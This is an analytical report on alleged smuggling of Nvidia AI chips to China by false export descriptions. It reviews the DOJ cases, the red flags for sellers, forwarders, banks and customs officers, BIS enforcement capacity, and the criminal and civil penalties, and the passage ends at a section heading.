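The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced new charges on 8 December and a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors now allege that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, and its customers. Shao allegedly financed purchases for them and coordinated shipments to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors say his company has links to both Megaspeed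 and the Chinese military.

Megaspeed is probably not Company-1, because Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, but it was still selling to Company-1 that spring. The new indictment suggests that the pressure for orders continued. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) quotes a July 2025 message in which Liaw allegedly asked Shao to order 256 servers quickly. Liaw also allegedly pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to finish their review faster.

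Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October. The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Under a plea agreement that EconoTimes dates to 12 November, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027.

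Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Megaspeed. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals", and Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting its chips.

### Estimates of total smuggling

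These prosecutions cover only part of the trade, and nobody has measured all of it. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting them out of the port and moving them through other countries. Misclassification belongs mainly to the second stage. Harithas found the details of chip smuggling unclear and argued that estimates should start from specific weaknesses in the supply chain.

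One of the best-known estimates of chip smuggling comes from Erich Grunewald, who commented on the Houston case, and Tim Fist. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The EarthMade allegations give a rough indication of how much of that total has reached the courts. If all the company's servers cost as much as the 27 sent to Kuala Lumpur, $300 million would buy about 1,070. At eight GPUs each, that is roughly 8,500 chips, or 6 per cent of the middle estimate, even if all of them were shipped in 2024. The true share could be quite different, because server prices vary and the estimate's range is so wide.

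PC Gamer's *Alleged three-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars* repeats a claim that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls in 2025. The Super Micro indictment alleges that one scheme moved at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks that spring, so $1 billion looks low as a total.

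No published estimate appears to count misclassified chips separately. Multiplying an estimate of all smuggled chips by the share of court cases that involve false items would not give a reliable figure, because the cases are not a random sample of smuggling.

### How often prosecutors allege a false item

The table compares the seven AI chip cases. "False item" means a false description or classification of the controlled hardware for export, so it excludes the dummy servers.

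| Case | False item? | Other main falsehoods | Quantity or value | Latest status established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston and New Jersey | yes, "adapters" and "contactor controllers" | users and destinations | at least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| ALX Solutions | possibly, in one shipment | destinations | at least 21 shipments | two arrested, August 2025 |
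| Janford Realtor | not alleged in the announcement | destinations, contracts | 400 A100s exported; two exports stopped | four charged, November 2025 |
| EarthMade | not specified | users and destinations | more than $300 million | Lui arrested, October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | no export took place | users in Thailand | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | awaiting formal charges, May 2026 |
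| Flying Tiger (Taiwan) | not established | user | 130 servers, 74 of which entered China | nine indicted, August 2026 |
| Super Micro and Megaspeed | not alleged in the announcements | users, leases, dummy servers | $2.5 billion in sales; at least $510 million diverted in weeks | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |

Misclassification plays a minor part in the cases that have come to light. All seven involve false users or destinations, but only the Houston case clearly involves a false description of the item, and ALX may be a second. The pattern is similar by value, since the Super Micro and EarthMade cases are each larger than Houston.

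Misclassification may play a larger part in smuggling as a whole, because the authorities are probably less likely to discover it. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department knew about the servers and could ask to see them. In the Houston case, filings for "adapters" continued for two months.

Suppose smugglers sent 100 shipments that named a false user and 100 that gave a false description of the item, and the authorities caught 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. The courts would see ten cases of false users and two of false items, although smugglers used the two methods equally often. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

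There is also some bias in the other direction, because false item descriptions can be easier to prove. Agents who open a box labelled "contactor controllers" and find A100s have physical evidence that the description was false. Proving that a company in Malaysia never meant to keep its servers can take bank records, private messages and help from another government. Prosecutors may therefore bring a larger share of the false-item cases they discover. This probably doesn't make up for the cases that nobody notices, but there is no good way to check.

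The cases also reflect the licence rules before November 2026. Smugglers in at least four of them allegedly named buyers or destinations in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so they had less need to lie about the hardware than they would now.

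## Spotting a false classification before the goods leave

A seller, a freight forwarder, a bank and a customs officer may all handle a shipment or its paperwork before it leaves the United States, and each sees a different part of the deal. The seller knows what the product is but may never see the export filing. The forwarder sees the filing but usually not the inside of the boxes, and the bank sees who pays whom. The customs officer can compare the filing with thousands of others but can open only some of the boxes.

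### When a warning sign creates a duty to ask

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, lets a company rely on what a customer says without investigating it, and repeat it in export documents, until the company comes across a "red flag". A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be going to an improper user, use or destination.

The company then has a duty to inquire. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the company should either drop the deal or send BIS what it knows, for example in a licence application, and wait.

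A company that goes ahead anyway risks having "knowledge" of a violation. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. Telling sales staff not to ask where goods are going therefore doesn't protect the company. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so the company can be liable even if a salesperson kept their doubts private.

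### The seller

The seller can read the model number, so it is rarely unsure of the classification. Its main risk is that a customer buys controlled chips inside the United States and someone else exports them under a false description, as allegedly happened in the Houston case. A domestic sale needs no export filing, but several red flags in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) apply to domestic customers as well as foreign ones. BIS issued the guidance on 13 May 2025, the day its agents removed the GPUs from the New Jersey warehouse.

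The guidance has 11 red flags, and the two about purchase history are the weakest. One covers customers that never received advanced chips before October 2022, and the other covers customers that did but have received many more since. The AI boom began at about the same time, so most honest buyers probably fit one or the other.

Questions about where the chips will run are more useful, because the seller can check the answers. BIS treats it as a red flag if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. It recommends getting a written statement from the data centre, backed by a site visit or an independent audit. Hsu's second order, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand, was for 300 baseboards. A server built around one can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the customer would have needed about 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. A seller could ask which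 building had that much power. BIS suggests extra scrutiny for data centres above 10 megawatts, but the red flag about infrastructure applies at any size.

Other red flags include a customer with almost no online presence and an end user whose address is a virtual office. The May 2025 guidance came too late to help Lenovo assess the long-inactive Hao Global, but BIS's older list already included customers with "little or no business background".

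BIS also recommends that sellers obtain a signed certification from the customer that lists the items with their ECCNs. This step bears most directly on misclassification, because a reseller who has signed a form classifying a baseboard as 4A090.a will find it hard to explain an export filing that treats the same board as EAR99.

In further guidance on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents had stayed in force while it was declining to enforce the AI diffusion rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to investigate their customers' corporate structure thoroughly. In the November 2026 rule, BIS required chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership as part of complying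 with the new data-centre control. Exporters must therefore make some inquiry for these exports even if there is no red flag.

One of the 2025 red flags needs updating. It covers buyers in countries to which exports required a licence at the time, and BIS identified those countries by country group. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are outside those groups, so a seller using the old wording should add them.

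Large manufacturers can fall short on these checks too. Dent reported in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (October 2026) that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

### The freight forwarder

The forwarder is the most likely of the four to see a false classification, but is poorly placed to recognise it. The May 2025 guidance covers advanced chips, so a forwarder who believes the boxes contain adapters has no reason to consult it.

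In its *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices*, BIS expects a forwarder that makes the export filing to obtain any missing ECCN or EAR99 designation from the exporter, resolve discrepancies between the invoice and the shipping instructions, and check the data before and after sending it. BIS tells forwarders to report the ECCN or EAR99 designation for all exports under its jurisdiction, although the regulations let many filers leave the field blank. A forwarder who follows this advice will have the exporter's own statement that the goods are EAR99, and an exporter's refusal to provide one is a red flag.

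Several other red flags need no knowledge of chips:

- The exporter cannot answer questions about its customers or the destination.
- A freight company is the product's final destination.
- The recipient's business has no obvious use for the goods.
- The foreign buyer arranges the shipment, and a company in a third country with no apparent connection to the deal pays for it.

The Houston filings, for example, named an air freight facility near Toronto as the final destination.

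A forwarder that has noticed signs like these can no longer defend a false filing by saying it relied on the exporter, because BIS allows that reliance only until a red flag appears.

### The bank

Banks usually see neither the goods nor the ECCN, but General Prohibition 10 of the EAR still bars them from financing or servicing goods when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. In *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), BIS accepts that banks generally can't check every payment for violations before it goes through, and recommends that they review transactions afterwards. A red flag found in a review can count as knowledge of a violation when the bank handles the customer's next transaction.

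The one exception is cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports. For these, BIS recommends checking the parties in real time against lists that include people it has barred from exporting and some companies on the Entity List. A newly formed shell company is unlikely to be on any of them.

Four of the red flags for banks are serious enough that BIS advises refusing further business if the bank can't resolve them:

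- a customer who withholds details such as the end user or the company's owners
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted list
- an address shared with a listed company, or one that BIS has identified as high-risk
- a last-minute change that moves a payment from a country of concern to another country or company

Hao Global's account had a different pattern. It received $1.5 million from Fortune Global and sent the money to Lenovo two days later. A bank could have asked why a Hong Kong logistics company was funding a small Texas firm's computer purchases. By then the deposit would have gone through, but Hao Global kept buying GPUs for months afterwards.

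A bank that suspects evasion files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, using a key term that marks it as an export control case. BIS sometimes responds with information that gives the bank knowledge of a violation, and the bank must then stop servicing those exports. The guidance is aimed mainly at Russia. BIS points banks to lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia, but it offers no similar list for AI chips and China.

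### The customs officer

Customs officers can see export filings, which the government keeps confidential. Customs and Border Protection and BIS can therefore find out whether the same "adapter module" has left under other exporters' names, which a forwarder cannot do.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check that compares the ECCN, export filing, invoice and purchase order with the licence, and then with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's records. They note that BIS has the authority to do this, but that it is unclear how systematically it does. They rate the check's effectiveness as low when used alone. Documents can be forged, so they expect it to work mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication.

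### Four checks on one pallet

Suppose a forwarder in Los Angeles receives a pallet bound for Malaysia. The papers describe ten "adapter modules" worth $1.8 million, with a net weight of 400 kilograms and a tariff code for computer parts. The exporter has declared that no licence is required and left the ECCN blank.

The pallet is invented, but two of the numbers come from the Houston case. One message in O'Neill's affidavit mentions "3 pallets/30 units", which is ten per pallet, and Hsu's first order cost $180,000 per baseboard. The 40-kilogram weight for a boxed baseboard is an assumption.

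**The forwarder can compare the exporter's classification with the manufacturer's** by asking for the maker, model and part number, then looking up the published code. If the exporter gives a genuine Nvidia part number, this may settle the question in minutes. If the brand has no website and no published classification, the forwarder has nothing to compare. It is also odd for an unknown company to make a product that sells for $180,000.

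**Comparing the description, tariff code, value and weight can help reveal a false classification.** The tariff code helps little, because the codes for computer parts cover both cheap brackets and expensive circuit boards. The value and weight are more useful. The figures below for the two kinds of adapter are rough illustrations.

| | The pallet | Laptop power adapters | Fast network adapters | GPU baseboards |
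|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per piece | $180,000 | $20 | $2,000 | $180,000 |
| Weight per piece | 40 kg | 0.4 kg | 0.5 kg | 40 kg |
| Value per kilogram | $4,500 | $50 | $4,000 | $4,500 |

At $4,500 per kilogram, the pallet is worth 90 times as much by weight as a load of power adapters. But data-centre network cards are also called adapters, and they are worth nearly as much per kilogram as the baseboards. A forwarder who looked only at value per kilogram would stop honest shipments of network cards. The forwarder can tell the two apart by the weight of each piece, because a baseboard weighs 40 kilograms and a network card weighs far less.

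**Checking the parties and the payment.** The forwarder looks for evidence that the exporter and the recipient are real businesses, and asks who is paying. If the exporter's address is a co-working space, the recipient is another freight company, and the money came from a Hong Kong firm that isn't named on the papers, the forwarder has several red flags as well as a suspiciously heavy "adapter", and must get an explanation before filing. Each of these flags may be innocent, since small companies share offices and corporate groups often pay through one subsidiary. In the Houston case, a visit to the exporter's Colorado address was enough to expose it.

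**Physical inspection** comes last because it takes the most time and delays honest exporters, but it is the only check that doesn't rely on paperwork. If the explanation is poor, the forwarder can refuse the shipment or contact BIS, and officers can open the boxes to look for labels stuck over other labels, a second layer of anti-tampering tape and serial numbers that the manufacturer doesn't recognise. They can also easily tell a baseboard from an adapter by eye, because a baseboard carries eight large GPU modules in two rows.

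### Why most alarms are false

The pallet stands out because the example contains only one. A government screening program has to find it among all the other filings.

Suppose exporters make 10 million filings a year and 200 of them conceal controlled AI chips. A program that looks for values and weights that do not fit the description flags 90 per cent of the disguised shipments and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would catch 180 disguised shipments but also flag almost 100,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 557 would be real.

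All these numbers are invented, and the true count of disguised shipments is unknown. If there were 2,000 disguised shipments instead of 200, about one alarm in 57 would be real, so officers would still spend nearly all their time checking honest exporters.

Checking for another trait improves the odds if the trait is much more common among smugglers than among honest exporters. The table adds two such tests. The exporter has no visible business in half of the remaining disguised shipments and 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. An unnamed company paid for 60 per cent and 2 per cent, respectively.

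| After this test | Disguised shipments left | Honest shipments left | Share disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 9,999,800 | 0.002% |
| Value and weight don't fit the description | 180 | 99,998 | 0.2% |
| Exporter has no visible business | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| An unnamed company paid | 54 | 10 | 84% |

Officers would now have 64 shipments to open instead of 100,000, and most would contain GPUs. But 146 of the 200 disguised shipments would have left the country. Officers can catch more by also stopping shipments that fail only two of the tests, but they would then open more legitimate ones.

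The last row is also too optimistic, because the tests overlap. An honest new company with no website may be more likely than an established one to have an unusual payer. If unnamed companies paid for 20 per cent of the remaining honest shipments instead of 2 per cent, 100 of them would be left, and the share of disguised shipments would fall to 35 per cent.

Some signs, such as a blank ECCN field, help very little in spotting smuggled goods. O'Neill calls a blank field a tactic for concealing a shipment's contents, which may well be true of the filings in that case. But if every smuggler and half of honest exporters left it blank, a blank would only double the odds of smuggling, from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000.

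The most useful information, such as the warehouse interview that led BIS to the relabelled GPUs, tends to come from outside the filing. Even if half of the reports from warehouse staff were wrong, a report would be far more useful to an officer than an alarm from the screening program. Sales records could also help if investigators can link the company that bought the chips to the one that exported the "adapters". In the Houston case, those companies had different names and were in different states.

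### How many people BIS has

BIS (2025) told Congress that its enforcement officers were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. In a 2,000-hour working year, that leaves about 44 hours for each case or lead. The Heritage Foundation's undated commentary *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counts 247 export enforcement staff. If they had to clear the 100,000 false alarms in the example, each would have about 400 a year on top of their existing work.

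The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS used the largest recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and a new office for the security of communications supply chains, rather than to look for AI chips. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

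The administration has since asked for much more. It requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $235 million, according to the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to help with licensing and serve as technical witnesses. Torres puts enforcement's share of the 2027 request at about $255 million, while a separate article from her firm, Torres Trade Law, gives $301 million, up from $122 million.

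The request would also pay for more export control officers, who are based abroad and check whether foreign companies follow US rules. There were 12 in June 2025, when BIS hoped to reach 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* reports that the 2027 request would raise the number from 25 to more than 65. These officers can find out whether servers reached the declared user, but they have no particular reason to visit a company recorded as buying adapters. The analysts and domestic agents would do more to catch false classifications before export.

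Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This may be true in cases against large companies, but it is less likely in cases against shell companies, which may have no money to pay fines.

### What data BIS has

More staff will achieve less if they can't search existing records. In 2022, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described government databases that crashed routinely and BIS analysts who worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. CSIS thought modest investment could make analysts five to ten times as productive.

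Senator Jim Banks raised the complaint again in May 2026, when he wrote to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, about the agency's "antiquated core technologies, software, and databases" and asked about its plans to use commercial data and software (*Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, criticises the way BIS receives intelligence, which it says comes as one-off products sent by email or passed on in calls. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said that BIS could benefit from more information about controlled goods leaving third countries (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Official*, 2025).

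BIS does not appear to have answered Banks publicly. Testifying to Congress in July, Kessler (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) defended the agency's record under President Trump and called earlier penalties for export violations "anemic". According to Torres Trade Law, Kessler also argued that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The 57 extra positions for leads and prosecutions would address part of the problem. The export filing system now has the automatic checks described earlier, but filings with false but consistent information still pass them.

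Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would upload their export documents and a large language model would compare them. This would save a great deal of reading, but it would not by itself reduce the share of false alarms, because applying the same test to the same filings faster would flag the same honest exporters. Adding records that the filing doesn't contain, such as the purchase order and the carrier's tracking data, would help more.

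There is also no good public measure of how well the current system works. The government does not appear to publish what share of exports officers physically examine, or how often they find a false classification. Opening boxes at random would be a slow way to find out. At the rate assumed in the example, officers who opened 1,000 random shipments would almost certainly find no disguised chips. If they opened 5,000 shipments flagged by the screening program, they could expect to find about nine.

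## Proving a deliberate misclassification and setting the penalty

Agents who open a box marked "adapters" and find GPUs can prove that the description was false. They still have to show who knew it was false and what each person understood about the law. Whether a case ends in a fine or a prison sentence depends largely on those facts.

### What the government has to prove

Civil liability under the EAR generally requires no proof of intent. BIS only has to show that an export needed a licence and didn't have one, or that the filing was wrong. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). A reseller who copied "EAR99" from an out-of-date spreadsheet is therefore liable, as a smuggler is, but the reseller's penalty should be much lower.

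Section 764.2 of 15 CFR lists the violations. Paragraph (a) covers unlicensed exports. Paragraph (g) prohibits making false or misleading statements or concealing material facts in export documents, during an investigation or in connection with an export. It applies to statements made to any US agency, directly or through someone else, so a seller who gives a forwarder a false description can violate it without using the filing system. By contrast, paragraph (e) requires knowledge of a violation, and paragraph (h) requires an intent to evade the rules.

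Prosecutors have several criminal statutes to choose from, and each has its own mental element.

| Provision | State of mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Civil violation of the EAR (50 USC 4819(c)) | none for most violations | the greater of $374,474 or twice the transaction value |
| Export Control Reform Act crime (50 USC 4819(b)) | acted wilfully | 20 years and $1 million |
| Smuggling (18 USC 554) | knew the export was against the law | 10 years and a fine |
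| False filing (13 USC 305) | knew the information was false or misleading, or knowingly used the filing system to further a crime | 5 years and $10,000 |
| General conspiracy (18 USC 371) | agreed to commit a federal crime or defraud the United States | 5 years and a fine |

"Wilfully" is the most demanding of these terms. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful, but need not have known which law prohibited it. In export cases, prosecutors typically try to show that the defendant knew the goods needed a licence.

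The smuggling statute, section 554, also covers people who never export anything. It makes it a crime to conceal, buy, sell or help to transport goods before export, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. It can therefore apply to warehouse workers who handle the goods with that knowledge.

The false filing statute applies whether or not the export requires a licence. An exporter can break it by knowingly declaring an H100 bound for Canada as an "adapter".

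### Evidence of knowledge

Private messages are often the most direct evidence of what an exporter knew. In the ALX case, the U.S. Department of Justice relies on messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. Such explicit messages are rare, so investigators usually have to infer knowledge from several pieces of evidence.

Relabelling is strong evidence of intent because somebody has to design, print and apply a false label, whereas a wrong code can be a mistake. The Houston labels covered Nvidia's barcode and trademark, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. According to Fox, a package from Hong Kong with hundreds more SANDKYAN labels later arrived at Asiacom Americas. The employee cooperating with BIS opened it, so it is better evidence of how the network operated than of what Yuan knew.

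Invented or empty companies can show that somebody planned the deception. Fox alleges that a Shengda employee, using a Chinese passport at the German consulate in China, registered the German company named as the recipient of the 85 A100s. The same employee was the contact for the Colorado company on the "adapter" filings. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) lists Hsu's vacant offices alongside false certificates that the chips would stay in the United States. A vacant office proves little by itself, but prosecutors can compare the specific claim in a signed certificate with shipping records.

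False answers to officials can be more damaging than the original filing, because by then the person knows the government is asking questions. When BIS requested documents about the 85 A100s, the Shengda employee allegedly sent the freight forwarder a "PCIE Module Catalogue". BIS already had the GPUs, and agents had opened every box.

The effort to recover the New Jersey goods produced similar evidence. One member of a chat that included Yuan explained how to complete the end-user paperwork. It would say that the modules were for use in the United States as backup for large simulations, and that the servers were for renting out computing power to fields such as electric vehicles, education and healthcare. A planning document in another chat listed questions for a US lawyer, including whether "the path of transaction we designed" violated the EAR. It also said there was "no way to explain"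 how the group had obtained 100 H200 cards and 29 motherboards.

Asking a lawyer whether a deal is legal normally counts in someone's favour. But here the deal had allegedly already happened in a different form, and the question was about a replacement version to show BIS.

Prosecutors still have to connect this evidence to each defendant. Yuan's colleagues wrote most of the planning messages, and being in a group chat doesn't prove that someone read or agreed with everything in it. Yuan's reply of "Alright" to the instruction not to mention China is better evidence, because Yuan wrote it. The defence may also question the cooperating employee's motives. Fox says the employee received no money or legal benefit for the information, but was seeking permanent residency in the United States.

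### Why Gong and Yuan faced different charges

Gong and Yuan allegedly worked for the same network, but the U.S. Department of Justice charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Prosecutors haven't publicly explained the difference. Judging from the two affidavits, the most likely reason is that prosecutors had better evidence of what Yuan knew about licensing.

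The messages from Gong that O'Neill quotes are about addresses, times and the number of units to relabel, and none mentions a licence. One of the workers said Gong never disclosed the purpose. Yuan, by contrast, was in chats about compliance forms, BIS and the EAR.

The agents' wording also differs in ways that fit this explanation. Fox states that Yuan and the companies involved had no licence and no pending application, and twice reports that agents found none for the detained goods. O'Neill mentions missing licences only for Hsu's exports. Both agents call false labelling a common tactic for avoiding inspections, but O'Neill adds that it can "allow for falsified EEI", meaning false export filings. For a smuggling charge, prosecutors could argue that Gong knew the labels would support false export papers, even if Gong did not know about 3A090.

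Section 554 describes concealing goods before export, which is close to what Gong allegedly arranged, so prosecutors may instead have chosen it because it fitted best. They may also have wanted a charge that was easier to prove. The ten-year maximum in the announcement is for smuggling, which O'Neill's complaint lists alongside the general conspiracy statute.

The difference may not have lasted, because a complaint is only the first charging document. Bloomberg Tax reports that both men have since been indicted for evading export control laws.

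### Common defences

Technical doubt is a reasonable defence when the correct code is uncertain. An exporter who honestly believed that a chip just under a threshold belonged in 3A991.p did not act wilfully, even if BIS later disagrees, but could still face a civil penalty. Technical doubt cannot explain a false description such as "adapter". The general complexity of the rules is a weaker excuse. In *United States v. Guo* (2011), a case about thermal cameras bound for China, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the export regulations were too vague to enforce, partly because prosecutors had to prove the defendant's guilty knowledge.

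**Honest reliance on a supplier or forwarder** can defeat a criminal charge. A small exporter that asked the manufacturer for a classification code, received the wrong one and used it has good evidence that it acted honestly. But the exporter must have given the other party the relevant facts, so a seller who described the goods as adapters can't blame the forwarder for repeating that description. Neither agent accuses the New York shipping company of knowing what was in the boxes.

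**Ignorance of the destination** matters most when exports to the declared country need no licence. If an employee sincerely believed that H100s were staying in Canada, it would be hard to prove that the employee wilfully exported them to China. But that belief is no defence to a charge of knowingly filing a false description of the chips. Deliberately avoiding learning the destination is no defence either, because courts in criminal trials use a wilful-blindness test from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, that is similar to BIS's rule on self-blinding.

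The timing of the alleged conspiracy is unlikely to give Yuan a complete defence. He could point out that it began for him on 21 May 2025, eight days after BIS had removed the New Jersey goods, when the GPUs could no longer have reached China. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003) that a conspiracy doesn't automatically end when the government seizes the goods and makes the plan impossible without the conspirators knowing.

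President Trump's change in policy on H200s gives the Houston defendants one more argument. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested to Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors could call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. Her view seems the better one, because the announcement came in December 2025 and could hardly have led anyone to believe in May that a licence was unnecessary.

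### When a court excludes evidence

EconoTimes reviewed five US chip cases and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of them, but it does not name the case or describe the evidence. The exclusion seems to be separate from the Houston dispute over White House records covered by Bloomberg Law, which was about what prosecutors had to disclose to the defence and did not keep any evidence from the jury.

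A ruling in a related field shows how a court can exclude a defendant's statements but allow other evidence. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, spoke to FBI agents for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle during a search. According to MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria found that the agents had violated Ding's *Miranda* rights, which require police to warn suspects in custody that they may stay silent and have a lawyer, and excluded the statements. Prosecutors could still use evidence from Ding's phone and computers because he had given up the passwords voluntarily. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

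The same division could matter in a chip case. If a court excluded a suspect's interview, prosecutors might still have the boxes, export filings and bank records. These prove who paid and that the description was false, but they may prove little about what the suspect knew. Losing the suspect's messages would usually weaken the case more than losing the interview.

Whose phone the messages came from also matters, because defendants can generally challenge only a search that violated their own privacy. O'Neill does not say how agents obtained the relabelling chat. If they found it on Engineer-1's phone, Gong probably could not get it excluded by arguing that the search was unlawful.

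### From the maximum to a likely sentence

The 20-year maximum that the U.S. Department of Justice cites for violating the Export Control Reform Act is a poor guide to actual sentences. Judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which they must consider but need not follow. For evading "national security controls" on exports, the guidelines set a base offence level of 26, or 63 to 78 months for someone with no criminal record. A timely guilty plea typically lowers that to between 46 and 57 months. Zuccarelli received 46 months for smuggling radiation-hardened chips, the bottom of that lower range.

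For most other export offences, the starting point is offence level 14, which corresponds to 15 to 21 months in prison. Defence lawyers in AI chip cases can argue for this lower level because "national security" is not among the listed reasons for controlling 3A090.a. The argument may well fail, because BIS adopted the chip rules explicitly to protect national security and courts have read the guideline's phrase broadly in other export cases.

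Lying to investigators can add charges. AsiaOne reports that Sun's guilty plea includes conspiring to defraud the United States, which covers agreements to obstruct a government agency's work by deceit as well as agreements to take its money. Prosecutors allege that Sun deceived Commerce Department inspectors in person.

### A civil penalty on a $30 million shipment

BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to a fixed sum or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025. It appears to have stayed there in 2026, because the government shutdown in autumn 2025 left a gap in the price index used for the adjustment.

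The fixed sum rarely sets the maximum penalty for AI chips. Twice the transaction's value is larger once the transaction exceeds about $187,000, slightly more than Hsu paid for one H100 baseboard. For a $30 million shipment, about the value of the goods BIS removed from New Jersey, the maximum is $60 million.

BIS's settlement guidelines, in a supplement to 15 CFR part 766, set a lower ceiling for many cases. Under the September 2024 revision, the starting figure for the penalty depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. BIS reserves "egregious" for serious cases and gives particular weight to wilfulness, awareness, harm to the purpose of the controls and the characteristics of the company.

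| $30 million shipment | Disclosed voluntarily | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | up to $15 million (half the transaction value) | up to $30 million (the transaction value) |
| **Egregious** | up to $30 million (half the statutory maximum) | up to $60 million (the statutory maximum) |

BIS then adjusts the starting figure. It can lower the penalty for exceptional cooperation, fixing the cause of the violation and a good compliance programme. It can also lower it if it would probably have approved a licence. Since January 2026, that last factor has been more useful to H200 sellers whose Chinese customers would pass BIS's review. Someone who hid the customer's identity will find it hard to show that BIS would have approved the sale.

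The 2024 revision removed the fixed percentages for most adjustments, so nobody can calculate a final penalty exactly. Under the older guidelines, exceptional cooperation without a voluntary disclosure usually cut the base penalty by 25 to 40 per cent. If BIS still used that range, a smuggler with a base penalty of $60 million who provided exceptional cooperation would pay $36 million to $45 million.

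One wrong code can also produce several violations. BIS's guidelines give a close example, in which an exporter misclassifies a product by mistake, ships it without the required licence, and files a declaration with the wrong ECCN and a false NLR. That is one unlicensed export and two false statements, which in theory would triple the maximum penalty for the $30 million shipment to $180 million. BIS says it considers whether the violations came from the same error and whether they caused separate harm, and it will often charge fewer of them.

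### Voluntary disclosure

A company that finds an old misclassification can report it to BIS under 15 CFR 764.5. For a significant violation, it sends an initial notice and then normally has 180 days to submit a full account with supporting documents. For minor or technical violations, BIS accepts a shorter account. Census rules separately require exporters to correct a filing once they know it is wrong.

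The notice has to arrive before BIS or another US agency learns of the same conduct from someone else and starts an investigation, so a company has a reason to report quickly, particularly if a warehouse worker or a bank may report the conduct first. BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

Disclosure to BIS does not prevent a criminal case, because BIS can refer the matter to the Justice Department. The department has its own policy on rewarding companies that report themselves, so a company that suspects an employee acted wilfully has to consider reporting to both.

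### What BIS has charged for mistakes and for concealment

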